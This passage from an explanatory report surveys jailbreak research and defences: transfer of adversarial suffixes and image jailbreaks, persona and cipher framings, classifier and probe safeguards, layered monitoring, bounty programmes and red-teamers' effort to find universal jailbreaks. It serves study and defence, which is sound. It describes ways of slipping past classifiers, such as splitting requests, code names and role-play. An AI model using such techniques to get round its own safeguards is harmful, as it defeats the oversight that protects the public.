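That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of averages, and the researchers didn't test it by swapping sources and targets. Ratios also become very large when an attack rarely works on the source. DrAttack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2.5% of the time, so a 10% success rate on a weaker model would give a ratio of 4. If jailbreaks do carry over more easily from strong models to weak ones, that is bad for the makers of weak models and mildly good for the leading companies. People who develop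 jailbreaks often prefer to practise on open-weight models, where no provider can close their accounts, and what they find there may not work on a better-defended system.

It is easier to break a new model by rerunning an attack method on it than by reusing a finished prompt, but rerunning the method doesn't work on every model. Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Adaptive separately on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them and at most 5% of the time on the other four.

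### Triggers and images that failed to transfer

Early results made transfer look more dependable. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to build nonsensical suffixes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* reports that these suffixes had success rates of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. The next year, Meade, Patel and Reddy replied with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which uses "trigger" to mean a string of this kind. Angell and colleagues cite it as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training.

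Later research supports Meade and colleagues' caution, though it doesn't show that suffixes never transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes suffixes built on two models at a time and tested on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed on every request with one of these models and fail on every request with another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer. One concerns how a model responds internally to the request without a suffix. By 2026, Angell thought that suffixes no longer worked well on most models.

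The failure to transfer seemed clearer for image jailbreaks. Some models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can alter an image so that the model answers harmful requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that such images hardly ever worked on other models, except those nearly identical to the one the image was built on, differing in one detail of their training. Images built on eight close relatives of the target transferred better than images built on one or two, but even these failed on a target that had gone through an extra stage of training. Rando and colleagues independently failed to get image jailbreaks to transfer.

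*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which Schaeffer also co-authored, offers an explanation. An attack that changes the words sent to a model can transfer because every model takes the same words as input, but one that changes the model's internal numbers usually can't, because those numbers are arranged differently in each model.

As a simplified example, suppose two models turn every text into two numbers and base their decision on only one of them. The first model uses the first number, and the second model uses the second. The models respond identically to every text, so a prompt that jailbreaks one also jailbreaks the other. But adding 3 to the first number inside each model changes only the first model's decision.

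Real models use thousands of numbers. If the second model's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, and *H* is how many numbers there are, the average size of the effect that carries over is about

√(2 / (π*H*))

of the original. With *H* at 4,096, that is roughly 1.2%, and it is as likely to push in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Images look like ordinary input but fall on the internal side of this division. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, explains that each model converts images into internal numbers through its own learned component. The theory predicts that image jailbreaks will transfer when two models happen to arrange those numbers alike, and the researchers built some that did. Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result therefore holds for most pairs of models but isn't a general law. The theory also explains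 why their few successes involved near-identical models.

### Reuse across requests also depends on the model

How often a suffix built for one harmful request works on others depends on the model as well as the suffix. Wertheizer and colleagues found that on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, suffixes carried over to other requests 51% of the time. After they altered the model with a defence called AnchorRep, the rate fell to 1.8%.

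AnchorRep adds a small set of new parameters to a model and trains them to make its internal representations of harmful requests unlike those of a second, unchanging model. The training used 30 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Since the defence could not have memorised particular suffixes, the drop in the suffixes' success suggests that they relied on something common to many requests, as one would expect if they weaken a shared refusal signal.

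The same change protected against jailbreaks developed on other models. The researchers tested five defended models with about 2,000 suffix attacks built on 20 source models, and at most 1.1% of the attacks succeeded on each. Before the change, 36% had succeeded on Mistral. Pushing the representations apart, on its own, made the models give garbled answers to harmless questions, so the training also had to hold the representations of harmless prompts in place.

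The AnchorRep defense was less effective when attackers could work directly on the defended model. It still lowered the attack success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, and raised it in none. But TAP, an attack that rewords the request in ordinary language, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% without the defense.

### Does plain language transfer better?

TAP's success raises the possibility that a story or an excuse carries over to other models better than a string of optimised nonsense. One reason to expect this is that every capable model can interpret a story about a grandmother, while a nonsensical string may depend on quirks of the model it was built on. In the agent competition described earlier, one participant's "holodeck" framing worked on nine models.

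The most quoted evidence is from the later version of Angell and colleagues' study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, in which persona-style jailbreaks transferred "far more often" than ciphers. A cipher is usually a simple rule for disguising a request, such as removing the vowels, and it can fail because the model can't decode the request. The finding shows that plain language transfers better than disguised language, but it doesn't compare persona-style jailbreaks with machine-optimised text.

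Xu and colleagues found that LLM-Adaptive, which optimises text by program, had the highest success rate on new models. Persuasion came second, but it kept 90% of the success it had on the source model, while LLM-Adaptive kept 46%. These figures favour LLM-Adaptive for getting the most answers from an unfamiliar model, and persuasion for predicting the result on one model from the result on another. LLM-Adaptive also places its optimised text inside a readable template, so it isn't a pure example of either optimised or readable prompts.

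The two categories overlap, because programs now write fluent excuses and stories as well as unreadable strings. Angell called "persona-based" attacks probably the most common and successful kind, but he included prompts that another model had rewritten to sound authoritative or educational. The evidence that readable framings transfer more reliably than unreadable strings is therefore suggestive at best. It comes mostly from open-weight models and from commercial models of 2025 or earlier. None of these studies compared a fixed role-play framing with a fixed optimised string on the leading models of 2026.

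### Screening prompts with a small model

Defenders can also use transfer. A classifier that reads only the user's prompt is quick, but it misses harmful requests that are well disguised. LlamaGuard 2, an open-weight classifier, caught only 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack had produced for a large Llama model. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but the provider must first run the large model to generate that answer.

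*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes sending the prompt to a very small model first. The small model writes several draft answers, and a classifier evaluates the prompt and the drafts together. If the jailbreak transfers to the small model, some of the drafts will be harmful and reveal what the user was really asking for. The large model receives the prompt only if the classifier does not flag it.

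The jailbreak doesn't have to transfer reliably. If it gets a harmful answer from the small model 10% of the time, and the drafts are independent, at least one of fifteen drafts will be harmful about 79% of the time. To check for such signals, the researchers generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models and gave them to six small ones, the largest with about a billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts differed detectably between malicious and harmless prompts.

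The method reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with running LlamaGuard 2 on the prompt alone. Compared with running LlamaGuard 2 on the large model's answer, it reduced the rate by an average of 17.4% and took 97% less time when protecting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three approaches correctly handled 98% of harmless prompts. But the improvements varied widely. The standard deviation of the 17.4% improvement was 44.7%, so the average is a poor guide to how well the method will work against any particular attack.

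The method is least likely to catch jailbreaks that only a capable model can follow. For example, a model with a few hundred million parameters would probably answer a Base64-encoded request with harmless nonsense, and it could do the same with a long, subtle story whose point it misses. An attacker who knew about the drafts could look for such prompts.

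## How providers defend against reusable jailbreaks

A small model's draft answer can expose a disguised request because it shows what the prompt would produce. Most defences that providers now rely on are also designed to detect dangerous content regardless of the story around it.

A provider could instead list known jailbreaks and block any prompt that matches one. This takes little compute and stops people who copy prompts from a website, but anyone can reword a role-play framing. Suppose the grandmother prompt still works when a user changes the relative, the relative's old job and the occasion for the story. With 20 choices for each, there are 8,000 versions, and the user needs only one that the provider hasn't listed.

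In the notation *R = M(T(P))*, the user can choose almost any transformation *T*, but the answer *R* must still fulfil the request *P* for the jailbreak to succeed. All 8,000 relatives must give roughly the same ingredients and steps, so a classifier that recognises those can block every version, including new ones. Keeping a model near its default character on the Assistant Axis targets the framing instead, and would probably do little against a user who skips the story and claims to have permission.

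### From written rules to a working classifier

The best-documented defence of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025. The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and content to block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The list needs both kinds of content because a classifier trained only on forbidden material might learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

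The researchers generate training examples rather than wait for real attacks. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known techniques and have it generate new attacks, some spread over a long conversation. The same forbidden content therefore appears in the training data inside many different stories, which should train a classifier to ignore the story.

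Finally, the researchers train two language models as classifiers, using these examples and harmless requests that contractors supplied. One checks the prompt and the other checks the answer. If a new danger comes up, the company can change the list and repeat the process.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is appearing on the screen, since nobody can take back words that the user has already read. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as

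max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ) > *τ*,

where *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t* and *τ* is the threshold. A fictional grandmother can talk about her rocking chair for three sentences and be cut off in the fourth, when she gets to the purification. The timing matters in practice. During testing, a fault let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one of them seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

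A user might try to get past the output classifier by asking the model to reply in a code that makes no sense without the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

### Two public tests and their costs

Sharma and colleagues used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to the ten-question contest described earlier, and 183 actively took part. They estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. In the most successful reports, participants mostly exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were nearly innocent or by drawing out very long answers that happened to touch on many points in the marking scheme.

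The prototype that achieved that result also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to deploy it. Willison was disappointed that the contest aimed at a single universal jailbreak, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Nine reports did describe techniques that got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, counting answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

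The researchers then built a more practical version, with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. It refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 from ordinary traffic, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Refusals rose more for people with questions about chemistry than for everyone else. The new version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

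In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was a borderline case, since it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last question, parts of the answer typed into the prompt. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

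Role-play was among the most successful strategies in Anthropic's week-long contest, along with codes and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. A classifier that looks for recipes can still detect one inside a story, but the story can supply an excuse for writing the recipe in disguise. The contest made attacks easier in two ways: an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A criminal would have had no grader but could have taken much longer than a week.

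### Checking the question and answer together

In the first system, one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer, so an attacker could split the evidence between them. Some attacks scattered fragments of a harmful request through innocent text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model write its answer in metaphors or code names that only the prompt explained.

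Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The large gap between the two attacks worried Sharma and colleagues, who described a successor system in January 2026. If one disguise weakens the model much less than another, somebody may find one that barely weakens it.

An "exchange classifier" evaluates the answer together with the prompt. If a prompt tells the model to call a chemical by a harmless name and the answer is a recipe that uses that name, the two look suspicious together, even if neither does alone. But this classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, which checked prompts and answers separately.

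To reduce the compute required, the researchers arranged the checks in stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because an alarm only triggers the second check.

The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, which reuses the activations the main model has already computed. At each token, the probe multiplies these activations by learned weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Training averages the totals over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word, such as one in a thriller, doesn't trigger the probe. For one open-weight model, Sharma and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion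 for a small separate classifier.

The probe sends roughly 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The researchers asked red-teamers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

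| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The improvement in security is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities: 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first system and one in 198,000 on the last. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the red-teamers' questions and rewards changed over time.

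### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6

OpenAI developed a similar design in a different way. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, describes the protections around a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A user might ask Sol, the most capable of the three, for help with a dangerous experiment on a virus.

The first defense is Sol's refusal training. If the model starts to answer anyway, activation classifiers monitor its internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they find one, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The text then resumes or stops for good.

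A two-tier monitor also scans the conversation. A fast classifier first checks only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about where the response fits in a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On deliberately difficult test cases, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. These rates don't apply to everyday traffic, but the gap is consistent with the difficulty of telling attackers from defenders in cybersecurity.

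OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks before the launch, and says it will continue searching while the models are in use. The search took more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor. The company used CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks that each require hundreds of actions, to test the best jailbreak it found. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so this technique barely reduced its ability, unlike the disguises that Sharma and colleagues tested. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time. That rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

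The zero applies only to that attack. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and the UK AI Security Institute kept finding others in cybersecurity. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to discover. It worries less about jailbreaks for individual tasks, because a serious intrusion takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would spend more and get worse results.

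The last protection works at the account level. Someone who asks about a weapon one small piece at a time may never trigger a block, so OpenAI's systems also look for patterns across an account's requests. They can respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or a ban. Businesses that build products on the models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

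These safeguards can also get in the way of honest users. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In biology, training made the model itself less restrictive. Sol gave acceptable responses to 98.9% of harmless test requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the company has a good monitor behind the model, but it makes the monitor more important.

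### How a safety margin works

To keep a safety margin against jailbreaks, providers block some requests that they believe are innocent. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and the requests a provider most wants to stop all score at least 80. A threshold of 75 would catch all of them, but a jailbreak that lowered scores by 10 points would bring a request from 80 down to 70 and get it through.

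If the provider sets the threshold at 50 instead, the same jailbreak fails on that request and works only on requests that score between 50 and 60, which are probably innocent anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would have to lower the scores of nearly all truly dangerous requests by more than 30 points. The drawback of the lower threshold is that it blocks everything that scores between 50 and 75, even when no one is attempting a jailbreak.

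Because harmful requests are so rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 10,000 |
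| Allowed | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Suppose a classifier catches 95 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of 10 million harmless ones, or 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of its blocks stops anything harmful. If a stricter setting catches 99 harmful requests but blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, the provider stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be well justified if the four requests concern a pathogen, but a terrible choice if they concern lockpicks.

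Nearly everyone who runs into a block is innocent, so the consequences have to be mild. When Fable 5 launched, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that could still answer many of them. Anthropic admitted at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

### Narrowing the margin after August 2026

Biology was the extreme case, because Fable 5 came out with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or homework.

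The classifiers still blocked professional research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, and better training data may not change that. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request for help with such work has the same content whether it comes from a drug company or a poisoner, so a classifier can't distinguish them by content, and the provider needs to know who is asking.

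Anthropic therefore offers less restricted models to people it has vetted, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. OpenAI has equivalents for both. None of these programmes removes all the safeguards. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, but its biology programme is only for vetted organisations, so an honest biologist who works alone can't use it.

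According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of this drop comes from a change in the rules, although Anthropic presents it as a drop in false positives. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often could not do, but it still may not write code to exploit them. After the government's restrictions in June, Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged more routine coding and debugging, and the change undid some of that inconvenience.

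### Why layers can fail together

Both companies describe their safeguards as layers, so that one catches what another misses. The arithmetic looks very encouraging. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or one attack in 400. But the second factor should be the share that the second layer misses *among attacks that have already got past the first*. If the same attacks fool both layers, that share is 100%, and the pair misses 5%, just as one layer would. If it is 60%, the pair misses 3%, which is twelve times the encouraging figure.

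The inventor of a universal jailbreak keeps changing it until it gets past every layer of defense at once, then uses it for one request after another. An average block rate is therefore misleading, because a system may stop 99.75% of all attempts but almost none from the person who has the technique.

The way a provider connects the layers also affects how many harmful requests get through. If either layer can block a request on its own, adding a second layer can only reduce the number of misses. In a staged system, the second check sees only what the first one flags. If the first stage misses 5% of harmful requests and the second misses 5% of the remainder, the system misses 9.75%, more than either would alone. Sharma and colleagues therefore set their first stage to flag very freely. For the same reason, a topic classifier that mistook a question about viruses for a bedtime story would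 be a serious weakness in OpenAI's monitor.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming contest, adding protections one at a time. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier added as well. The output classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the other defenses. That is a real gain, though a layer that missed only 5% of attacks, independently of the other defenses, would have stopped 95% of them.

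Designers can try to make their defenses less likely to fail on the same prompts. When Sharma and colleagues scored about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe agreed less closely with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. Anthropic suggests that an attacker can control what a model writes much more easily than its internal activity, which the probe reads. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". However, the tests of the probe used attacks that people had made for other systems, so an attacker who could test prompts against the combined system might find some that fool both parts.

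Account enforcement is the layer least likely to fail at the same time as the others, because it responds to the search for a jailbreak as well as to its use. If each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that the provider closes the account, someone who needs 500 attempts to find a universal jailbreak has a 99.3% chance of losing the account along the way. Enforcement protects less against people who spread their attempts over many accounts or practise on an open-weight model, and even less against those who get a finished technique from someone else and rarely fail.

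### Looking back over stored conversations

Some checks are too slow or too prone to false alarms to block anything in real time, but can still find misuse afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

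On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example above of 10 million requests, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms. That would be intolerable if every flagged request were blocked, but the method is useful for deciding what to examine next. Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

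Its obvious weakness is that the same model has the conversation and assesses it, so a story that persuades Claude to help might also persuade it that the help was harmless. But the research on refusal signals found that models can represent a request as harmful even while they comply with it, and a direct question outside the story may reveal this. The 78% doesn't resolve the question, because it measures agreement with another classifier over all kinds of misuse, not performance against universal jailbreaks.

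Providers can review past conversations only if the data has been kept. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic keep customers' data. Many businesses don't want a supplier to hold their conversations, so in autumn 2026 Anthropic began to introduce storage on cloud systems that the customer controls. Automated checks can still run, but the customer carries out any human review unless it arranges otherwise. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This will presumably make misuse by those customers harder to investigate, though they are also the customers Anthropic knows most about.

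### Taking the knowledge out of the model

Classifiers and account bans protect only models that run on the provider's own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but a user with some skill can remove that training. The remaining defense is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that even a perfect jailbreak can't extract it.

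The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and made available for download the next month. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

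The modest effect isn't surprising, because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Removing knowledge may work better for biology, where a weapon could depend on specialised facts that appear in few documents. Even then, a user could paste a relevant paper into the prompt or train the model further on the missing material. Removal also makes the model less useful to defenders, and the developer can't restore the knowledge for trusted users as easily as it can switch off a classifier.

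### Bounties and disclosure

No provider can test every framing, so it helps when outsiders report one that works. The provider can then fix that weakness and possibly many similar ones, because methods for building classifiers can turn a few examples of an attack into a large training set. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of universal jailbreaks in biology and related fields. In July 2026, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

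The sharpest criticism of these arrangements came from Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, in AI Frontiers in August 2026. They object mainly to the secrecy. To enter the paid programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher must be accepted and must sign an agreement not to disclose anything without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses it has already fixed.

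Such secrecy is a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports a jailbreak that affects five companies to one of them may not be free to warn the other four. The company that receives the report also decides how serious it is, usually by criteria the researcher can't see, and has an incentive to rate it as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert.

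Anthropic's cybersecurity programme avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, but these give them no way to describe a technique. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

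Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a personal interest, since both do the kind of work they want companies to reward, and some of their evidence comes from their own experience. Companies also have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, because anyone who reads it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but would allow researchers to inform governments and other affected companies at once, and to describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

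For the longer term, the article proposes an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and publish each company's response times. The CERT Coordination Center has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988, and it published the notice about the "Inception" jailbreak. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Center's process. The tool can deliver a report to every company whose model is affected but has no way to make them act on it.

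## What it takes to find a universal jailbreak in current models

OpenAI expects some universal jailbreak to exist for any model, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found one in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Testers therefore learn little about how good a model's protections are from the fact that it has one. They learn more by measuring the effort needed to find it, in expert hours, computing time or money. An effort figure means little on its own, though, because a skilled tester with inside information can take a morning to break safeguards that an outsider might never break.

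### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing on models released up to October 2025. In the safeguards tests, the institute's staff arranged with AI companies to pose as attackers and try to extract answers that company policies forbid. Their universal jailbreaks reliably produced such answers, which were close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

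The institute compared the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, for requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The two attacks performed similarly, so the institute describes the difference as roughly fortyfold in effort.

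With only one search per system, some of that gap could be luck. Suppose each minute of searching has the same small chance of success, however long the search has already lasted. For two equally well-defended systems, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + *r*).

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which gives a chance of about 2.3%. The second system was therefore very probably harder to break, but how much harder is uncertain. On the same assumption, a single seven-hour search is compatible with an average search time anywhere from about two hours to more than 270 hours.

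Two systems are also too few to establish a general trend, and UK AISI found that progress was uneven. Some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. The same model could take much longer to jailbreak on biology than on other subjects, and even within one subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models were also quick to jailbreak.

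The institute found that models' capability, measured by a difficult science test, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences. Greater capability can even help the attacker, who might converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret.

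These times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a comparable attack. The comparison also doesn't show whether a novice could have used the answers, because it counts only how often the model complied.

### Six hours on GPT-5.5

According to OpenAI, the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in April 2026 took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop. That is close to the seven hours above, but the two figures are for different systems and subjects, so they can't be used to judge whether safeguards improved in between.

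OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the institute reported the attack. The version it then gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside red-teamers, and it says the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that those campaigns had verified. This is reassuring about those attacks, but no one independently confirmed that the final safeguards stopped the institute's attack, which had worked on every request.

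The safeguards worked better in biology. Experts who kept trying could get the model to produce answers it should have refused, but the separate classifier identified the most important of these jailbreaks. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the severe ones that its testers had identified and verified. This difference fits UK AISI's finding that biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. Cybersecurity is probably harder to defend partly because legitimate and criminal work overlap more there.

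### GPT-5.6 and testers with inside information

UK AISI tested the safeguards for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, over several rounds, and OpenAI made changes in response to the institute's findings. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

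OpenAI tried to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch. The institute still expects further red-teaming to find similar ones, and its results over successive rounds support this. Fixing one jailbreak left enough other weaknesses for an expert to find another fairly quickly.

The testers had help that a criminal wouldn't have. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer. They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in an earlier collaboration, OpenAI helped even more by supplying unreleased prototypes and models with certain guardrails removed, and by switching off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

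As a simplified example, suppose a prompt must get past three checks, an attacker can adjust a different part of it for each check, and each adjustment has a one-in-ten chance of working. An outsider who learns only whether the whole prompt succeeded needs all three adjustments to work at once, which has a one-in-1,000 chance and so takes about 1,000 tries on average. A tester who can see which check blocked the prompt can get past the checks one at a time, in about 30 tries.

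The outsider also risks losing the account. If each failed try has a 1% chance of closing it, as in the earlier example, the risk is about 26% after 30 failures, and closure is almost certain after 1,000. Real checks are not so neatly separated, and nobody has measured how much time the inside information saved. But "within hours" is too short an estimate for someone of equal skill who has only a normal account.

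The result is worth taking seriously because a determined group can work for months, longer than UK AISI's testers spent on any one round, and can learn from techniques others have published. Attackers could also get inside information from a leak. Giving testers more access than attackers have lets a company find weaknesses first. If it tested only against uninformed outsiders, it would be relying on its design staying secret.

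Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI asked them to focus on universal jailbreaks. It first checked whether a technique produced forbidden answers to several different requests, then tried the promising ones on long cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI says it dealt with all the organisations' findings before launch.

### A price in dollars

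FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak by its cost. FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit that automatically recombined parts of known jailbreaks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions. They then estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that passed their three-quarters threshold for universality.

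| Model | Estimated cost of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in cybersecurity, $58 across all domains |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |

The $58 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is for the attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain but evidently fell short of the threshold in biology. Even so, the gap between the models is very large. Some parts of successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thinks a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

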